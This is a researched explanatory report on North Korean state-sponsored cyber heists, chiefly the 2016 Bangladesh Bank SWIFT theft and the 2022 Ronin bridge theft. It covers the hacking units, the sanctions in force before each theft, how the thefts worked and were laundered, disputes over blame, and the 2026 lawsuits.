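# North Korean cyber heists that accepted attribution for large payoffs

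## North Korea's hackers, the sanctions on them, and what accepting attribution means

In North Korean cyber heists, state hacking units steal from banks and cryptocurrency companies to earn foreign money. The best-known thefts were from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016, the Ronin bridge (a service for moving cryptocurrency between networks) in 2022, and the cryptocurrency exchanges Bybit in February 2025 and Binance in October 2026. Investigators have publicly blamed North Korea for all four. Pyongyang has denied allegations of hacking, according to iTnews Asia's *UN experts investigate 58 cyberattacks by North Korea*. The thefts have continued and grown.

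Attribution means a government or investigator publicly names who did something. A state accepts attribution when it goes ahead with an operation even though it expects to be named. Such a state might also steal other things that can be copied over a network, such as the weights of an advanced AI model, which are the numbers the model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model.

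### The units and their many names

Most of the hackers work for the Reconnaissance General Bureau (RGB), North Korea's main foreign intelligence agency. The most detailed public description of them comes from the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of eleven governments, including those of the United States, South Korea and Japan, that tracks breaches of UN sanctions on the country. Its report *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) places at least seven distinct hacking groups inside the RGB's 3rd Bureau, which handles technical reconnaissance. (DPRK is short for the country's official name.) Four of the groups belong to the 110 Research Institute, and much of their work is raising money. Other offices mostly do espionage. The 63 Research Center targets diplomats and foreign-policy researchers, and Office 970 targets defence and nuclear firms. One MSMT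 government thinks Kim Jong Un probably communicates directly with the operational units for significant operations.

The labels are confusing because outsiders invented them. Security companies sort the malicious software, servers and working habits they see into clusters and name each one, and two companies often give the same cluster different names. "Lazarus Group" is the loosest label. Journalists have used it for almost any North Korean hacker, while the MSMT keeps it for the four groups under the 110 Research Institute. Governments have also classified the groups differently. The US Treasury described Andariel as part of Lazarus when it sanctioned Andariel in 2019, according to The Diplomat (2019), but the MSMT puts Andariel in Office 970.

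"APT38" and "Bluenoroff" are older names for a team that the RGB set up in 2016 or 2017 to steal cryptocurrency, after other units had succeeded in robbing banks. Analysts now think this was two groups, CryptoCore and TraderTraitor. The MSMT attributes to TraderTraitor about $2.58 billion of the $2.8 billion in cryptocurrency that North Korea stole between January 2024 and September 2025, including the Bybit theft, but attributes the Bangladesh Bank theft to Temp.Hermit, a different group in the same institute. So "Lazarus" did both if the name means the whole institute, but probably not if it means a single team.

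### Why the state steals, and how much

North Korea needs dollars, euros or yuan to buy anything abroad, and sanctions have closed off most of the legal ways of earning them. The U.S. Treasury wrote in its 2025 announcement *Treasury Sanctions DPRK Bankers and Institutions Involved in Laundering Cybercrime Proceeds* that the government "explicitly tasks its hackers to raise revenue". According to the MSMT, the hackers turned to cryptocurrency around 2017, when the domestic economy was worsening, sanctions were tightening and the new exchanges had weak security. The MSMT estimates that cryptocurrency thefts supplied about a third of the country's foreign-currency revenue in 2024. The thefts and arms sales to Russia together made up most of that revenue, and probably let North Korea earn more that year than before the UN expanded its sanctions in 2016 and 2017.

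Other estimates are higher. A senior Biden administration official said that around half of North Korea's foreign earnings came from cybercrime, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*. A UN panel reported in 2024 that the proceeds had funded as much as 40% of the country's weapons programmes, according to DW's *How crypto heists help North Korea fund its nuclear program* (2024). These shares measure different things, and none is an audited figure. The MSMT's estimate of a third, for instance, uses the coins' value on the day of the theft and does not subtract what the thieves lose in laundering them.

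The most recent running total comes from TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, published on 30 October 2026. It counts about $12.8 billion stolen in 100 incidents since 2017, including $7.4 billion in 2026. The total covers only cryptocurrency, so it leaves out the Bangladesh Bank theft. TRM sells tracing and compliance services to exchanges and governments, and it gains customers when the threat looks large.

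A check against official figures is possible for the years up to 2025:

| Period | Official estimate | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2023 | about $3 billion | UN panel of experts, 58 suspected attacks |
| 2024 | at least $1.19 billion | MSMT |
| 2025 | more than $2 billion | US State Department |

The State Department figure appears in Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). The official estimates total roughly $6.2 billion, compared with TRM's $5.4 billion excluding 2026. Part of the gap may exist because the UN panel included attacks it only suspected. Even within a single year, counts differ depending on the threshold for inclusion. For 2024, the MSMT lists only the 31 thefts it could attribute with a high degree of certainty, while the Wilson Center gives 47 incidents worth $1.34 billion.

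Almost all of the 2026 figure comes from the Binance theft, which TRM values at $6.36 billion, half of its total for all years. That was the coins' value when they moved. EconoTimes' *TRM Labs Links $6.3 Billion Binance Theft to North Korea-Linked Hackers* (2026) explains that they were worth $6.23 billion at the prices current when TRM reported. This difference accounts for some of the spread in published figures. Five thefts (Binance, Bybit, Ronin, Bitget and DMM Bitcoin) make up $9.1 billion of the $12.8 billion total. The other 95 incidents average about $39 million each, so mistakes about a few of them would hardly change the total. A wrong attribution of Binance would halve it, but the US Justice Department has reached the same conclusion as TRM about that theft.

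### The sanctions in force before each theft

The UN Security Council has passed nearly a dozen sanctions resolutions against North Korea since 2006, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About Sanctions on North Korea*. Each responded to a nuclear or missile test, according to the Korea Economic Institute, and none to a theft. The early resolutions restricted weapons materials, and later ones restricted the industries in which North Korea trades.

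When the hackers robbed Bangladesh Bank in February 2016, four of the ten resolutions that the MSMT treats as relevant to North Korean hacking were in force, including a freeze on the assets of listed people and organisations. The United States had embargoed North Korea during the Cold War under the Trading with the Enemy Act, according to the National Committee on North Korea's *Sanctions Special Report*. In 2008 it declared a national emergency over the country's nuclear material and carried over measures from that Act, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *North Korea Sanctions Fact Sheet* (2022). It also sanctioned the RGB in 2015. But there was still much to restrict. The UN did not list the RGB until March 2016, and the United States had taken North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2008, as EBSCO's *Sanctions Against North Korea (2017)*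 notes.

By the time of the Ronin theft in March 2022, most of the room for further sanctions was gone. All ten UN resolutions were in force, the last adopted in 2017. They required UN members to freeze the RGB's assets, expel people working for it, ban joint ventures with North Korean entities and send North Korean workers home by the end of 2019. The US Treasury had sanctioned Lazarus, Bluenoroff and Andariel by name in September 2019.

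In 2023, before the Bybit theft of February 2025, the Treasury sanctioned the RGB's Technical Reconnaissance Bureau and the 110th Research Center beneath it, according to OCCRP's *U.S. and South Korea Sanction North Korean Cybercrime Bureaus*. The 110th Research Center is evidently the institute to which the MSMT assigns TraderTraitor. The hackers who robbed Bybit therefore belonged to an office already under US sanctions, inside an agency under US and UN sanctions, in a country under a national emergency order.

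The people and companies sanctioned between the Bybit and Binance thefts were associates of the hackers. In November 2025, the U.S. Treasury sanctioned eight individuals and two entities for laundering, including several bankers posted in China and Russia. In late October 2026, about the time of the Binance theft, it announced sanctions on ten more individuals and one entity in *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*, for helping North Koreans who take remote computing jobs under false identities. A U.S. designation blocks any property under U.S. jurisdiction and forbids Americans to deal with the sanctioned person. It also exposes foreign banks that do business with that person to penalties. A hacker in Pyongyang has little property in the United States, so sanctions mainly affect the banks and traders the regime needs.

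Existing sanctions could still have been enforced better. The MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), published six weeks before the Binance theft, describes North Korean workers still earning money abroad despite the UN ban, and the team had sent advance notices about them to 35 countries. The claim that little was left to restrict is weak for 2016 but strong from 2022 onwards, and it applies more to the rules than to their enforcement.

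### How a thief gains the power to move money

Banks hold accounts with one another, so a central bank can spend dollars it keeps in New York by sending the bank there a payment order, a message that gives the account to debit, the amount and the recipient. These orders usually travel over SWIFT, a network that carries instructions but not money. The receiving bank checks that the order came through the sender's authenticated connection, then pays. A thief who can send orders from inside that connection therefore looks just like the account's owner. But a bank transfer passes through several institutions with staff and opening hours, and any of them can question or hold an order.

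Cryptocurrency has no such chain of clerks. A blockchain is a public ledger, copied across many computers, that records how much each address holds. Every address has a private key, which is a very large secret number. To move coins, the owner's software signs the transfer, using the key and the transfer's details to produce a signature. Anyone can check the signature against the address without learning the key. If the signature is valid, the computers that run the ledger record the transfer, regardless of who signed it or what they thought they were approving. Ordinarily, nobody can undo it. A thief can therefore take the coins by stealing keys, taking over the system that signs, or tricking the rightful signers into approving the wrong transfer.

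Exchanges hold coins for millions of customers in hot and cold wallets. A hot wallet's keys are on systems connected to the internet, so the exchange can pay out withdrawals quickly. A cold wallet's keys are kept offline, and the wallet connects only when funds have to move. Large transfers often need signatures from several people, so one stolen key is not enough. Many exchanges also hire outside custody companies to store keys or supply the signing software. This adds protection but gives hackers another company to break into, and the MSMT finds that TraderTraitor has attacked such suppliers since at least mid-2024. Offline keys do not prevent theft if the signers' screens show a false destination, as happened at Bybit.

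Two blockchains ordinarily cannot exchange coins directly, so customers use a bridge. A customer deposits coins with the bridge on one chain, and the bridge locks them and issues matching tokens on the other. Returning the tokens releases the original coins. Many bridges keep all customers' deposits in one place and have a small number of key holders approve releases. A thief with enough of those keys can take the original coins without returning any tokens, leaving customers with tokens but without coins to back them.

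### Detection, attribution and what "accepted" means

"Getting caught" in a heist can mean that the victim notices before the money moves, that the victim notices afterwards, or that someone publicly names the thief. News reports often treat these three events as one.

If the victim detects the hackers before the money moves, it refuses to sign the transfer, replaces the keys and shuts them out, and their preparation is wasted. The hackers therefore take great care to avoid detection. At Bybit's software supplier, they worked during the hours when the employee whose access they had stolen was normally at his desk, and their altered code acted only on particular Bybit wallets, according to the Wilson Center. Bybit's staff realised something was wrong only after the transfer.

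A victim that notices the theft afterwards has little time to respond. TRM Labs says most of the money left Binance in about 20 minutes, so even a very quick alarm came late. The victim can still ask others to freeze the coins, which blocks them from moving. This works for stablecoins, whose value follows a currency such as the dollar, because the company that issues them can usually disable them at a given address. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer. After the Binance theft, TRM counted nearly $2.7 billion frozen and $2.4 billion that the attacker still held in assets no issuer could freeze.

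An issuer needs only the address holding stolen coins to freeze them. Attribution usually comes later and needs different evidence. The Korea Times' *Blockchain analysis firm TRM says N. Korea behind $6.3 bil. Binance crypto* (2026) reported that TRM blamed TraderTraitor for the Binance theft within about a day. The US Justice Department followed on 12 November, two weeks after the theft, when it announced court permission to seize over $1.2 billion of the money, according to *US moves to disrupt North Korean crypto theft* (Reddy, 2026). Naming the thief has legal and diplomatic uses, since it supports charges and sanctions and gives a firmer basis for seizure. An ordinary criminal would fear arrest, but a state employee in Pyongyang is out of reach of an American court, and the employer was already under sanctions.

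North Korea's acceptance of attribution can be inferred from its hackers' conduct, without a published order or a defector's testimony. The clearest evidence is the timing of the Bybit theft. On 23 December 2024 the FBI, with Japanese police and a US defence agency, publicly blamed TraderTraitor for stealing $308 million from the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin. The MSMT attributes an $85 million theft from the exchange Phemex, on 23 January 2025, to the same group. The hackers broke into Bybit's supplier in early February and stole from Bybit on 21 February. They began the Bybit intrusion after the FBI had named them, so it is hard to believe they expected to stay anonymous. The MSMT calls North Korea a "highly risk-acceptant" actor.

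The repeated thefts suggest that the prospect of being named has not been enough to stop the largest operations, but they don't reveal what North Korea's leadership thinks. It might weigh each operation and judge that being named would do little harm, or it might simply set revenue targets that the units meet as best they can. Accepting attribution also doesn't mean wanting it, since the hackers use false identities to get in and disguise the trail of the coins to get paid. The record is biased too, because a theft enters these totals only once someone has attributed it to North Korea. Operations that escaped attribution, or that the regime called off for fear of it, are missing.

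## The Bangladesh Bank theft of 2016

Bangladesh Bank keeps part of the country's reserves in a dollar account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed). In early February 2016, hackers used the bank's own SWIFT connection to send the New York Fed 35 payment orders totalling $951 million. They got $81 million, then the largest sum anyone had stolen from a financial institution by hacking.

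Most of what the public knows about the intrusion comes from two documents. *Two bytes to $951m* (2016), by the British defence company BAE Systems, analyses the software that hid the transfers. *Criminal Complaint* (Shields, 2018) contains an FBI agent's affidavit supporting US charges against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. The U.S. Department of Justice announced the charges in September 2018 in *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*. The affidavit had to show only probable cause, and no court has tested it because Park has never stood trial.

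### A year inside the network

According to Shields, the hackers first researched Bangladeshi banks on 7 and 8 October 2014. On 29 January 2015 they sent ten emails to sixteen addresses at Bangladesh Bank, posing as a job applicant and linking to a supposed CV. Someone using the sending account had looked up cover letters the same day. The hackers sent two more emails to ten recipients on 23 February. At least three of the bank's computers tried to download the linked file, and Shields concludes that the hackers got in this way.

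By March the thieves had moved through the network and installed a backdoor, a program that lets an intruder return after losing access. Its traffic looked like ordinary encrypted web traffic, which many monitoring systems ignore because they cannot read it. In May someone opened accounts at a Manila bank under invented names to receive the money. The thieves reached the computers that could send it about eight months later.

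Shields does not explain the long wait, but he shows that the group was targeting other banks in the meantime. In August 2015 it sent 25 more emails to staff at several Bangladeshi banks, and in December it sent fraudulent SWIFT orders from a bank in Vietnam. It was also studying how banks pay each other. The user of an account accessed from a North Korean internet address visited a SWIFT user guide and looked up the codes that identify banks in payment orders. Days before a 2016 theft from a victim Shields does not name, the same user checked the time zone of an intermediary bank.

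On 20 January 2016 the hackers installed a second backdoor at Bangladesh Bank. It ran in a computer's memory and copied itself to the disk only when the machine was shutting down, so an examiner searching the disk would have found little. On 29 January, a year to the day after the first emails, they moved to SWIFTLIVE, the system at the centre of the bank's payment messaging, and made at least four attempts to log in. One attempt used the name of a South American currency exchange that the group was also attacking, but that had no account on the system. Shields thinks the hackers made this mistake because they were running several break-ins at once.

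SWIFTLIVE ran Alliance Access, the program the bank used to exchange SWIFT messages with other banks. According to Dark Reading's *Malware At Root Of Bangladesh Bank Heist Lies To SWIFT Financial Platform*, the hackers had obtained the credentials the bank used for approvals, and their malware did not depend on a flaw in SWIFT's software itself. Their orders therefore carried the bank's real authentication, so only the contents could have made the Fed suspicious.

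### Thirty-five orders and a long weekend

The hackers sent the orders on the evening of Thursday 4 February, after staff in Dhaka had gone home. New York is eleven hours behind Dhaka in winter, so the orders arrived during the Fed's working day. Bangladesh's weekend is Friday and Saturday, while the weekend in New York and Manila is Saturday and Sunday. Manila's banks were also closed the following Monday for the Lunar New Year.

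| Date | Dhaka | New York | Manila |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 4 February | open | open | open |
| Friday 5 February | closed | open | open |
| Saturday 6 February | closed | closed | closed |
| Sunday 7 February | open | closed | closed |
| Monday 8 February | open | open | closed |
| Tuesday 9 February | open | open | open |

On each of four days in a row, at least one of the three cities was on holiday. No published document shows that the hackers chose the date for this reason. But they had kept the Manila accounts ready since May, and the search for an intermediary's time zone shows that someone in the group was thinking about opening hours.

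Reuters reported in July 2016 that the Fed first rejected all 35 orders because they lacked the names of the intermediary banks that would pass the money on. The hackers added the names and resent the orders. This time the Fed carried out five, worth $101 million, and held the other 30.

| Orders | Amount | Share of $951 million | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $850 million | 89.4% | held by the New York Fed |
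| 1 | $20 million | 2.1% | stopped on the way to a payee in Sri Lanka |
| 4 | $81 million | 8.5% | paid to accounts in Manila |

A spelling mistake in the Sri Lankan order affected only $20 million, about 2% of the attempted sum, though a popular story says it saved Bangladesh a billion dollars. The hackers typed "Fandation" instead of "Foundation" in the name of the payee, the Shalika Foundation. Deutsche Bank, an intermediary, noticed the error and asked Bangladesh Bank about it. Shields credits the recipient bank with stopping the payment, but both it and Deutsche Bank may have played a part.

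The Fed's hold saved far more money, and it also seems to have owed a lot to luck. The Manila accounts were at a branch of Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC) on Jupiter Street. According to Reuters, "Jupiter" was also part of the name of a shipping company under US sanctions on Iran, and the match led Fed staff to look at the orders more closely. They then saw a central bank apparently sending very large sums to private individuals. This account doesn't explain why four orders that also named the Jupiter Street branch went through. Whatever the exact sequence, the check that saved most of the money was meant to catch payments to sanctioned companies, and Bangladesh might have lost several hundred million dollars more if the accounts had been at a branch on another street.

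### What the malware hid, and for how long

The malware that BAE Systems examined interfered with all three ways Bangladesh Bank could discover the orders after they went out. Alliance Access kept a copy of each message in a database, statements from the Fed showed the account's balance, and a printer in the bank's offices produced paper confirmations.

The malware first changed two bytes of the SWIFT software in the computer's memory so that the program treated a failed security check as passed, which let the malware alter the database. It then searched messages for the details of the fraudulent orders and deleted the matching records. It changed the amounts in messages about the account's balance to hide the missing money. It also intercepted the confirmations and sent altered copies to the printer. Meanwhile, it reported every hour to a server outside the bank whether anyone had logged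 in to or out of the SWIFT system. That server was in Egypt, according to Nextgov's *Bangladesh Bank Robbers Compromised Global Financial System to Hide Their Tracks* (2016).

The program that BAE analysed was built to keep the printer running with false confirmations, although many accounts state that the malware switched the printer off. False confirmations would have aroused less suspicion than printing nothing. On Friday, however, staff found that the printer had produced nothing overnight, which they took for an ordinary fault. BAE had only part of the hackers' toolkit, so another program may have stopped the printer on purpose, or the false confirmations may have failed to print. If the files' timestamps are genuine, the hackers built one component on 4 February and two more on 5 February, including the one that altered the records. They were apparently still writing the software for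 the cover-up after the first orders had gone out, so they may have been improvising.

The program ran in a loop until 6am on Saturday 6 February and then stopped. Hiding the loss permanently would have required it to run much longer. But the greatest risk to the hackers was discovery on Friday, the last day before the break when banks in both New York and Manila were open. If the duty staff in Dhaka had read true confirmations on Friday morning, around midday in Manila, they could have asked RCBC to block the accounts that afternoon and contacted the Fed when it opened in the evening, Dhaka time.

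Bangladesh Bank staff got the system working on Saturday and found queries from the Fed about payments that nobody had ordered, but the Fed was closed. On Monday the bank asked RCBC to stop payment, but RCBC was closed for a holiday. The malware had delayed the bank's response by about a day and a half, and the weekend and holiday added three more days. The bank knew of the theft before most of the cash was gone, but could not reach anyone who would act on it.

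### From Jupiter Street to the casinos

The money arrived on Friday in four accounts with fictitious owners. According to later testimony to the Philippine Senate, about $58 million left the accounts on Tuesday 9 February, after the requests to stop payment had reached RCBC. If the branch had acted on them when it opened, it could still have saved more than two thirds of the $81 million. RCBC later found a remainder and returned $68,000 to Bangladesh Bank on 16 February, according to The Daily Observer.

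The money went from the accounts to Philrem, a remittance company, which changed it into pesos. It then went to three casinos, partly through junkets, the agents who bring in rich gamblers and handle their money. Casinos are useful to launderers because they break the paper trail. A customer can buy chips with stolen pesos and pass them to other players at a table, and whoever cashes them in leaves with money that looks like winnings. In early 2016, the Philippine law against money laundering did not cover casinos, so they had no duty to report large or suspicious transactions. Congress extended the law to casinos in 2017.

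The operation depended on people in Manila to open accounts with false papers, approve withdrawals and deliver cash, which made it traceable in a way the hacking did not. In 2019 a Philippine court convicted Maia Deguito, the former manager of RCBC's Jupiter Street branch, of money laundering. The country's central bank had already fined RCBC one billion pesos, about $21 million.

A casino owner gave up about $15 million, which the Philippine government handed to Bangladesh, and $66.4 million remains missing, according to bdnews24.com (2026). The missing sum is 82% of what the thieves received and 7% of what they tried to take. It is unknown how much of the missing money reached Pyongyang, because the helpers must have taken a share.

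### Was it a noisy theft?

Security specialists call an attack noisy when defenders can easily notice it in progress. This one made almost no noise until the evening of 4 February. The hackers spent more than ten months inside the network, disguised their traffic, deleted records of their log-ins and wrote software specifically for this victim. These precautions are inconsistent with a regime that does not care about being caught.

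The hackers' payment orders drew attention at the Fed within hours because they asked for almost a billion dollars in one night, mostly for accounts no central bank would normally pay. Smaller orders over several weeks might have looked more natural, but each would have given the bank another chance to reconcile its accounts and find the intruders. The bank was also certain to notice a missing $81 million before long. The hackers seem to have accepted that the bank would discover the theft and tried only to control when that happened.

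The hackers had good reason to fear early detection. According to Shields, the same group broke into other banks, where staff either discovered it before any fraudulent transfer or reversed the transfers afterwards. He estimates that the group tried to steal well over $1 billion from financial institutions between 2015 and 2018. The Bangladesh Bank theft is famous because it succeeded, so it makes the method look more effective than it was.

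It is harder to tell whether the hackers also expected to be named. The FBI had publicly blamed North Korea for the attack on the film company Sony Pictures in December 2014, and the United States had sanctioned the RGB at the start of January 2015. The first emails to Bangladesh Bank went out that same month, so a public accusation had not deterred the group. But the accusation concerned sabotage, not robbery, and nobody had yet caught a state stealing from a central bank in this way. In April 2016 BAE Systems still listed the culprit's identity as unknown. The United States brought charges two and a half years after the theft, based partly on email accounts and code that the hackers had reused from the Sony attack. They may have hoped that this theft would stay unsolved. The case for accepted attribution is therefore weaker here than for Bybit, where the FBI had named the same team for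 a similar theft only weeks earlier.

### The quarrel over blame

Bangladesh Bank, SWIFT and the New York Fed each said the fault lay elsewhere. The Fed said that the orders had passed SWIFT's authentication and that nobody had broken into its own systems. Bangladeshi officials answered that authentication did not excuse paying strangers out of a central bank's reserves, and the finance minister threatened to sue. SWIFT said that its network had not been compromised and that customers were responsible for securing the computers they connected to it.

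Police in Dhaka blamed both the bank and SWIFT. The bank had used $10 switches to connect the computers in its local networks, according to Insurance Journal (2016), a sign that it had spent little on protecting them. Mohammad Shah Alam, a police official, argued that SWIFT should have pointed out the weakness. He had found no evidence that it did so before the theft, according to Fortune (2016). On 25 April 2016 SWIFT released a software update against the malware and told its customers to check their own security.

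Each defence was accurate but incomplete. The hackers entered through the bank's own network, and the SWIFT network and the Fed's computers worked as designed. The weakness was in the design, which let anyone who controlled one customer's terminal spend that customer's money and edit its record of the spending. Of the three, only the Fed could have questioned the orders before paying. Its approval of five of them is the hardest decision to defend, because it had already rejected all 35 once that day.

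Many people in Bangladesh suspect that insiders at the bank helped. In June 2026 the Criminal Investigation Department (CID) of the police sent the attorney general a draft charge sheet accusing 64 people and institutions in Bangladesh and abroad, according to Ekushey TV (2026). Naya Diganta's *আতিউরসহ অভিযুক্ত ৬৪ জন* reports that ten are prominent Bangladeshis, including Atiur Rahman, the bank's governor at the time of the theft. The list also includes the bank official who filed the original police complaint. Around the same time, a whistleblower alleged a cover-up in an interview described in Kallol's *Bangladesh Bank Heist*. No court has tested any of these accusations.

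The technical evidence can be explained without an insider. Phishing explains the entry, a year in the network gave the hackers time to learn the bank's routines, and their research shows that they taught themselves how SWIFT payments work. The group also used related tools to break into banks in several other countries. But Shields was making a case against a North Korean programmer and states that he left out much of what investigators knew, so his silence about insiders does not clear anyone. Officials may also have been negligent, or slow to admit the loss, without having helped the thieves. Rahman kept the theft from the finance minister for about a month and resigned in March 2016, after the Philippine press had reported it. The only inside help proved in court was at RCBC.

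### The lawsuits in 2026

Bangladesh Bank has sued RCBC, a solvent bank that handled the money, but not the Fed, SWIFT or North Korea, which has no assets within easy reach. It first sued in a federal court in Manhattan in 2019. That court dismissed the case, and in May 2020 Bangladesh Bank filed a new one in New York's state courts against 20 people and companies.

In January 2023 the state court refused to dismiss the suit and ordered the parties into mediation. A court deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling was not a finding that RCBC had intentionally taken part in the theft, although The Business Standard's *Reserve heist* reported it as one. An appeal court narrowed the case on 29 February 2024. It dismissed three claims based on conversion (taking someone else's property), according to Inquirer's *RCBC mulls over appeal of NY decision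 on Bangladesh cyberheist* (2024). It also removed four defendants connected with RCBC from the case, according to The Daily Star's *NY court allows BB’s lawsuit over reserve heist to proceed*. The operator of Solaire, one of the casinos, was already out of the case because the New York courts had no jurisdiction over it, GGRAsia reported.

The parties are still gathering evidence in the rest of the suit. Three witnesses testified in November and December 2025, according to the judge's order of 19 January 2026 in *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp* (Masley, 2026). RCBC also tried to prevent the questioning of Helen Yuchengco-Dee, according to the New York Supreme Court's *Bangladesh Bank vs. Rizal Commercial Banking* (2026). Bangladesh Bank's former governor, Ahsan Mansur, was due to testify on 10 April, according to The Financial Express' *Ex-BB chief Mansur to testify in NY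 court on April 10* (2026). When the judge issued another order on 21 April (Masley, 2026), the remaining defendants were RCBC, Philrem, seven named individuals, including Deguito, and some unnamed ones. The parties were disputing who must testify and which of RCBC's documents are privileged.

Masley sealed 31 documents, wholly or in part, in those two orders. Many concern the Philippine central bank's investigation of RCBC, which Philippine law keeps secret, and others are RCBC's internal audits. The best evidence about why the branch released the money may therefore not become public unless the case goes to trial.

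A court in Dhaka has ordered the confiscation of the full $81 million from RCBC, according to The Daily Observer. The court cannot collect the money in Manila by itself, and in November 2026 bdnews24.com reported that $66.4 million was still missing. The criminal case in Dhaka dates from 15 March 2016, when Bangladesh Bank filed a complaint that named no suspects. On 25 November 2026 the Criminal Investigation Department missed the deadline for its investigation report for the hundredth time, and the court gave it until 30 December.

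## The Ronin bridge theft of 2022

On 23 March 2022, North Korean hackers stole 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a dollar stablecoin, from the Ronin bridge. The coins were worth about $540 million that day. Sky Mavis, the game company that ran the bridge, noticed the theft six days later.

### What the bridge was for

Sky Mavis makes Axie Infinity, a game in which players collect cartoon creatures called Axies and have them fight each other. Each Axie is a token that its owner can sell, and players earn other tokens by winning. According to *Who hurts most in $600 million Axie heist?* (Servando and Nicolle, 2022), about 40% of active players lived in the Philippines, and many relied on the game for part of their income.

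Ethereum, the blockchain whose currency is ether, was poorly suited to such a game because a single transaction could cost tens of dollars and take minutes or even days (White, 2022, *The Axie Infinity hack, what happened*). Sky Mavis therefore built Ronin, a separate blockchain on which nine known operators, called validators, approved transactions. Players brought ether in over the bridge and received matching tokens on Ronin, which White compares to casino chips.

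To get ether back, a player returned the tokens on Ronin, and the validators signed a message confirming the return. The player then sent the signatures to the bridge's contract on Ethereum, a program that held everyone's deposits. The contract had no access to Ronin's ledger, so it released the ether if at least five of the nine validators had signed.

Sky Mavis set the threshold at five signatures because some validators' computers kept falling behind the chain, according to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022). A higher threshold would have delayed withdrawals whenever a few of them fell behind. But the company ran four of the nine validators, so its own network held four of the five signatures needed to control all the deposits.

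Other bridges don't rely on such a group of signers. *Hedge Funds on a Swamp* (Azad, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes bridges that use Ethereum itself to check what happened on the other chain. Some make customers wait seven days for a withdrawal so that anyone has time to challenge a false one.

### From one employee to five signatures

Sky Mavis published its account of the break-in in April 2022, in Ronin's *Back to Building*. It says staff were under constant spear-phishing attack (phishing aimed at particular people) "on various social channels", and that the hackers compromised one employee, who no longer works there. The hackers used that employee's access to get into the company's systems and reach its four validators. The account does not mention a job offer.

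The Block's *How a fake job offer took down the world's most popular crypto*, published in early July 2022, cites two anonymous people with direct knowledge of the matter. They said that a senior engineer at Sky Mavis had applied for a job at a company that did not exist. After several rounds of interviews, the engineer received a generous offer as a PDF, and opening it let spyware into Sky Mavis's systems. One of the two said the first approaches came through LinkedIn. Sky Mavis declined to comment.

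Some later reports, such as TechRadar's *An elaborate LinkedIn scam led to one of the largest heists*, credit the story of a fake LinkedIn recruiter to Sky Mavis's own post-mortem, which makes it look better confirmed than it is. The story is still plausible, because it would fit the company's reference to social channels and, according to The Record, UN experts have described North Korean hackers posing as recruiters elsewhere. At Bangladesh Bank, the hackers had posed as a job applicant. If The Block's sources are right, the hackers first approached Sky Mavis's staff in 2022, so the whole operation took less than twelve weeks, compared with a year from the first emails at Bangladesh Bank.

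The fifth signature came from the Axie DAO, a community-run organisation that supports the game and operated its own validator. In November 2021 Ronin had so many users that Sky Mavis asked the DAO to help it process transactions free of charge. The DAO put Sky Mavis on an allowlist, which let the company sign transactions on the DAO's behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. Three months later the hackers, who now had access to Sky Mavis's systems, obtained the DAO's signature through the server that the company had used for free transactions.

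The company's statements differ on whether the hackers also copied the DAO's private key. In one passage, the company lists it among five stolen keys, but elsewhere it says only that the hackers "got the signature". This made no difference to the bridge, because its contract accepted any valid signature.

The validators' lack of independence mattered more than their small number, which Sky Mavis at first blamed. The hackers got five of the nine signatures by breaking into one company. A threshold of six would have stopped them with the signatures they had, although they might then have looked for a way to get a sixth.

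### Two withdrawals with nobody in between

The hackers sent the contract two withdrawal requests, one for the ether and one for the USDC, each with five valid signatures. The contract checked only the signatures, so it paid both, even though nobody had returned any tokens on Ronin. In *Lessons Not Learned*, a study of 72 bridge hacks, Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand (2026) point out that the contract "worked exactly as written". An audit of its code would therefore have found no bug. They count eleven hacks in which thieves gathered enough signing keys to approve a release. Losses totaled about $1.1 billion, roughly half of it from Ronin.

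The thieves received the full amount they requested. Unlike in the Bangladesh Bank theft, no correspondent bank handled the transfer to the thieves' address, so nobody could query the amount, hold the payment or recall it.

The thieves could have withdrawn much more. According to Forta's *DeFi targeted by State Sponsored Adversaries* (2022), the bridge held nearly $3.6 billion, most of it in AXS, the game's own token. The same five signatures would have released the AXS too. Forta, which runs a network for monitoring blockchains, suggests the thieves either overlooked the AXS or realised they could not sell so much of it. The second explanation is more likely. The price of AXS fell by more than 10% on the news of the theft alone, and a thief selling billions of dollars' worth would have driven it down much further.

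BlockSec's *Tracing the Stolen Fund of the Ronin Bridge* (2022) shows that the hackers immediately swapped the stolen USDC for ether, which no issuer could freeze.

### Why the reported values differ

Published values for the theft run from $540 million to about $625 million, although everyone agrees on the number of coins. The values differ because the price of ether rose by about 15% between the theft and its announcement on 29 March. The tracing company Elliptic used the price on the day of the theft, according to CryptoNewz's *Over USD 600M Stolen in Blockchain Bridge Hack* (2022). Most news reports, including SiliconANGLE's *$615M stolen from Ronin Network, the blockchain behind ‘Axie Infinity’ game* (2022), used the price on the day they were published. By June the price had collapsed, and Bloomberg's *Axie-Infinity Developer to Reimburse Hack Victims, Restart Ronin* (2022) valued the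 same coins at about $216.5 million.

| Date of the price | Value of the stolen coins | Implied price of one ether |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March 2022 (theft) | $540 million | about $2,960 |
| 29 March 2022 (announcement) | $615 million | about $3,400 |
| 23 June 2022 | $216.5 million | about $1,100 |

The $540 million figure is the right one to compare with TRM Labs' figure for Binance. None of these values measures what North Korea received, which depended partly on when the thieves sold.

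### Six days without an alarm

The theft emptied the pool on Ethereum but left every player's balance on Ronin unchanged, so players saw no sign of it. New deposits kept arriving, and the bridge could presumably pay small withdrawals out of them. On 29 March a user tried and failed to withdraw 5,000 ether, worth about $17 million. Sky Mavis first learned of the theft from that user's complaint. The company admitted in its post-mortem that it "didn't have a proper tracking system for monitoring large outflows".

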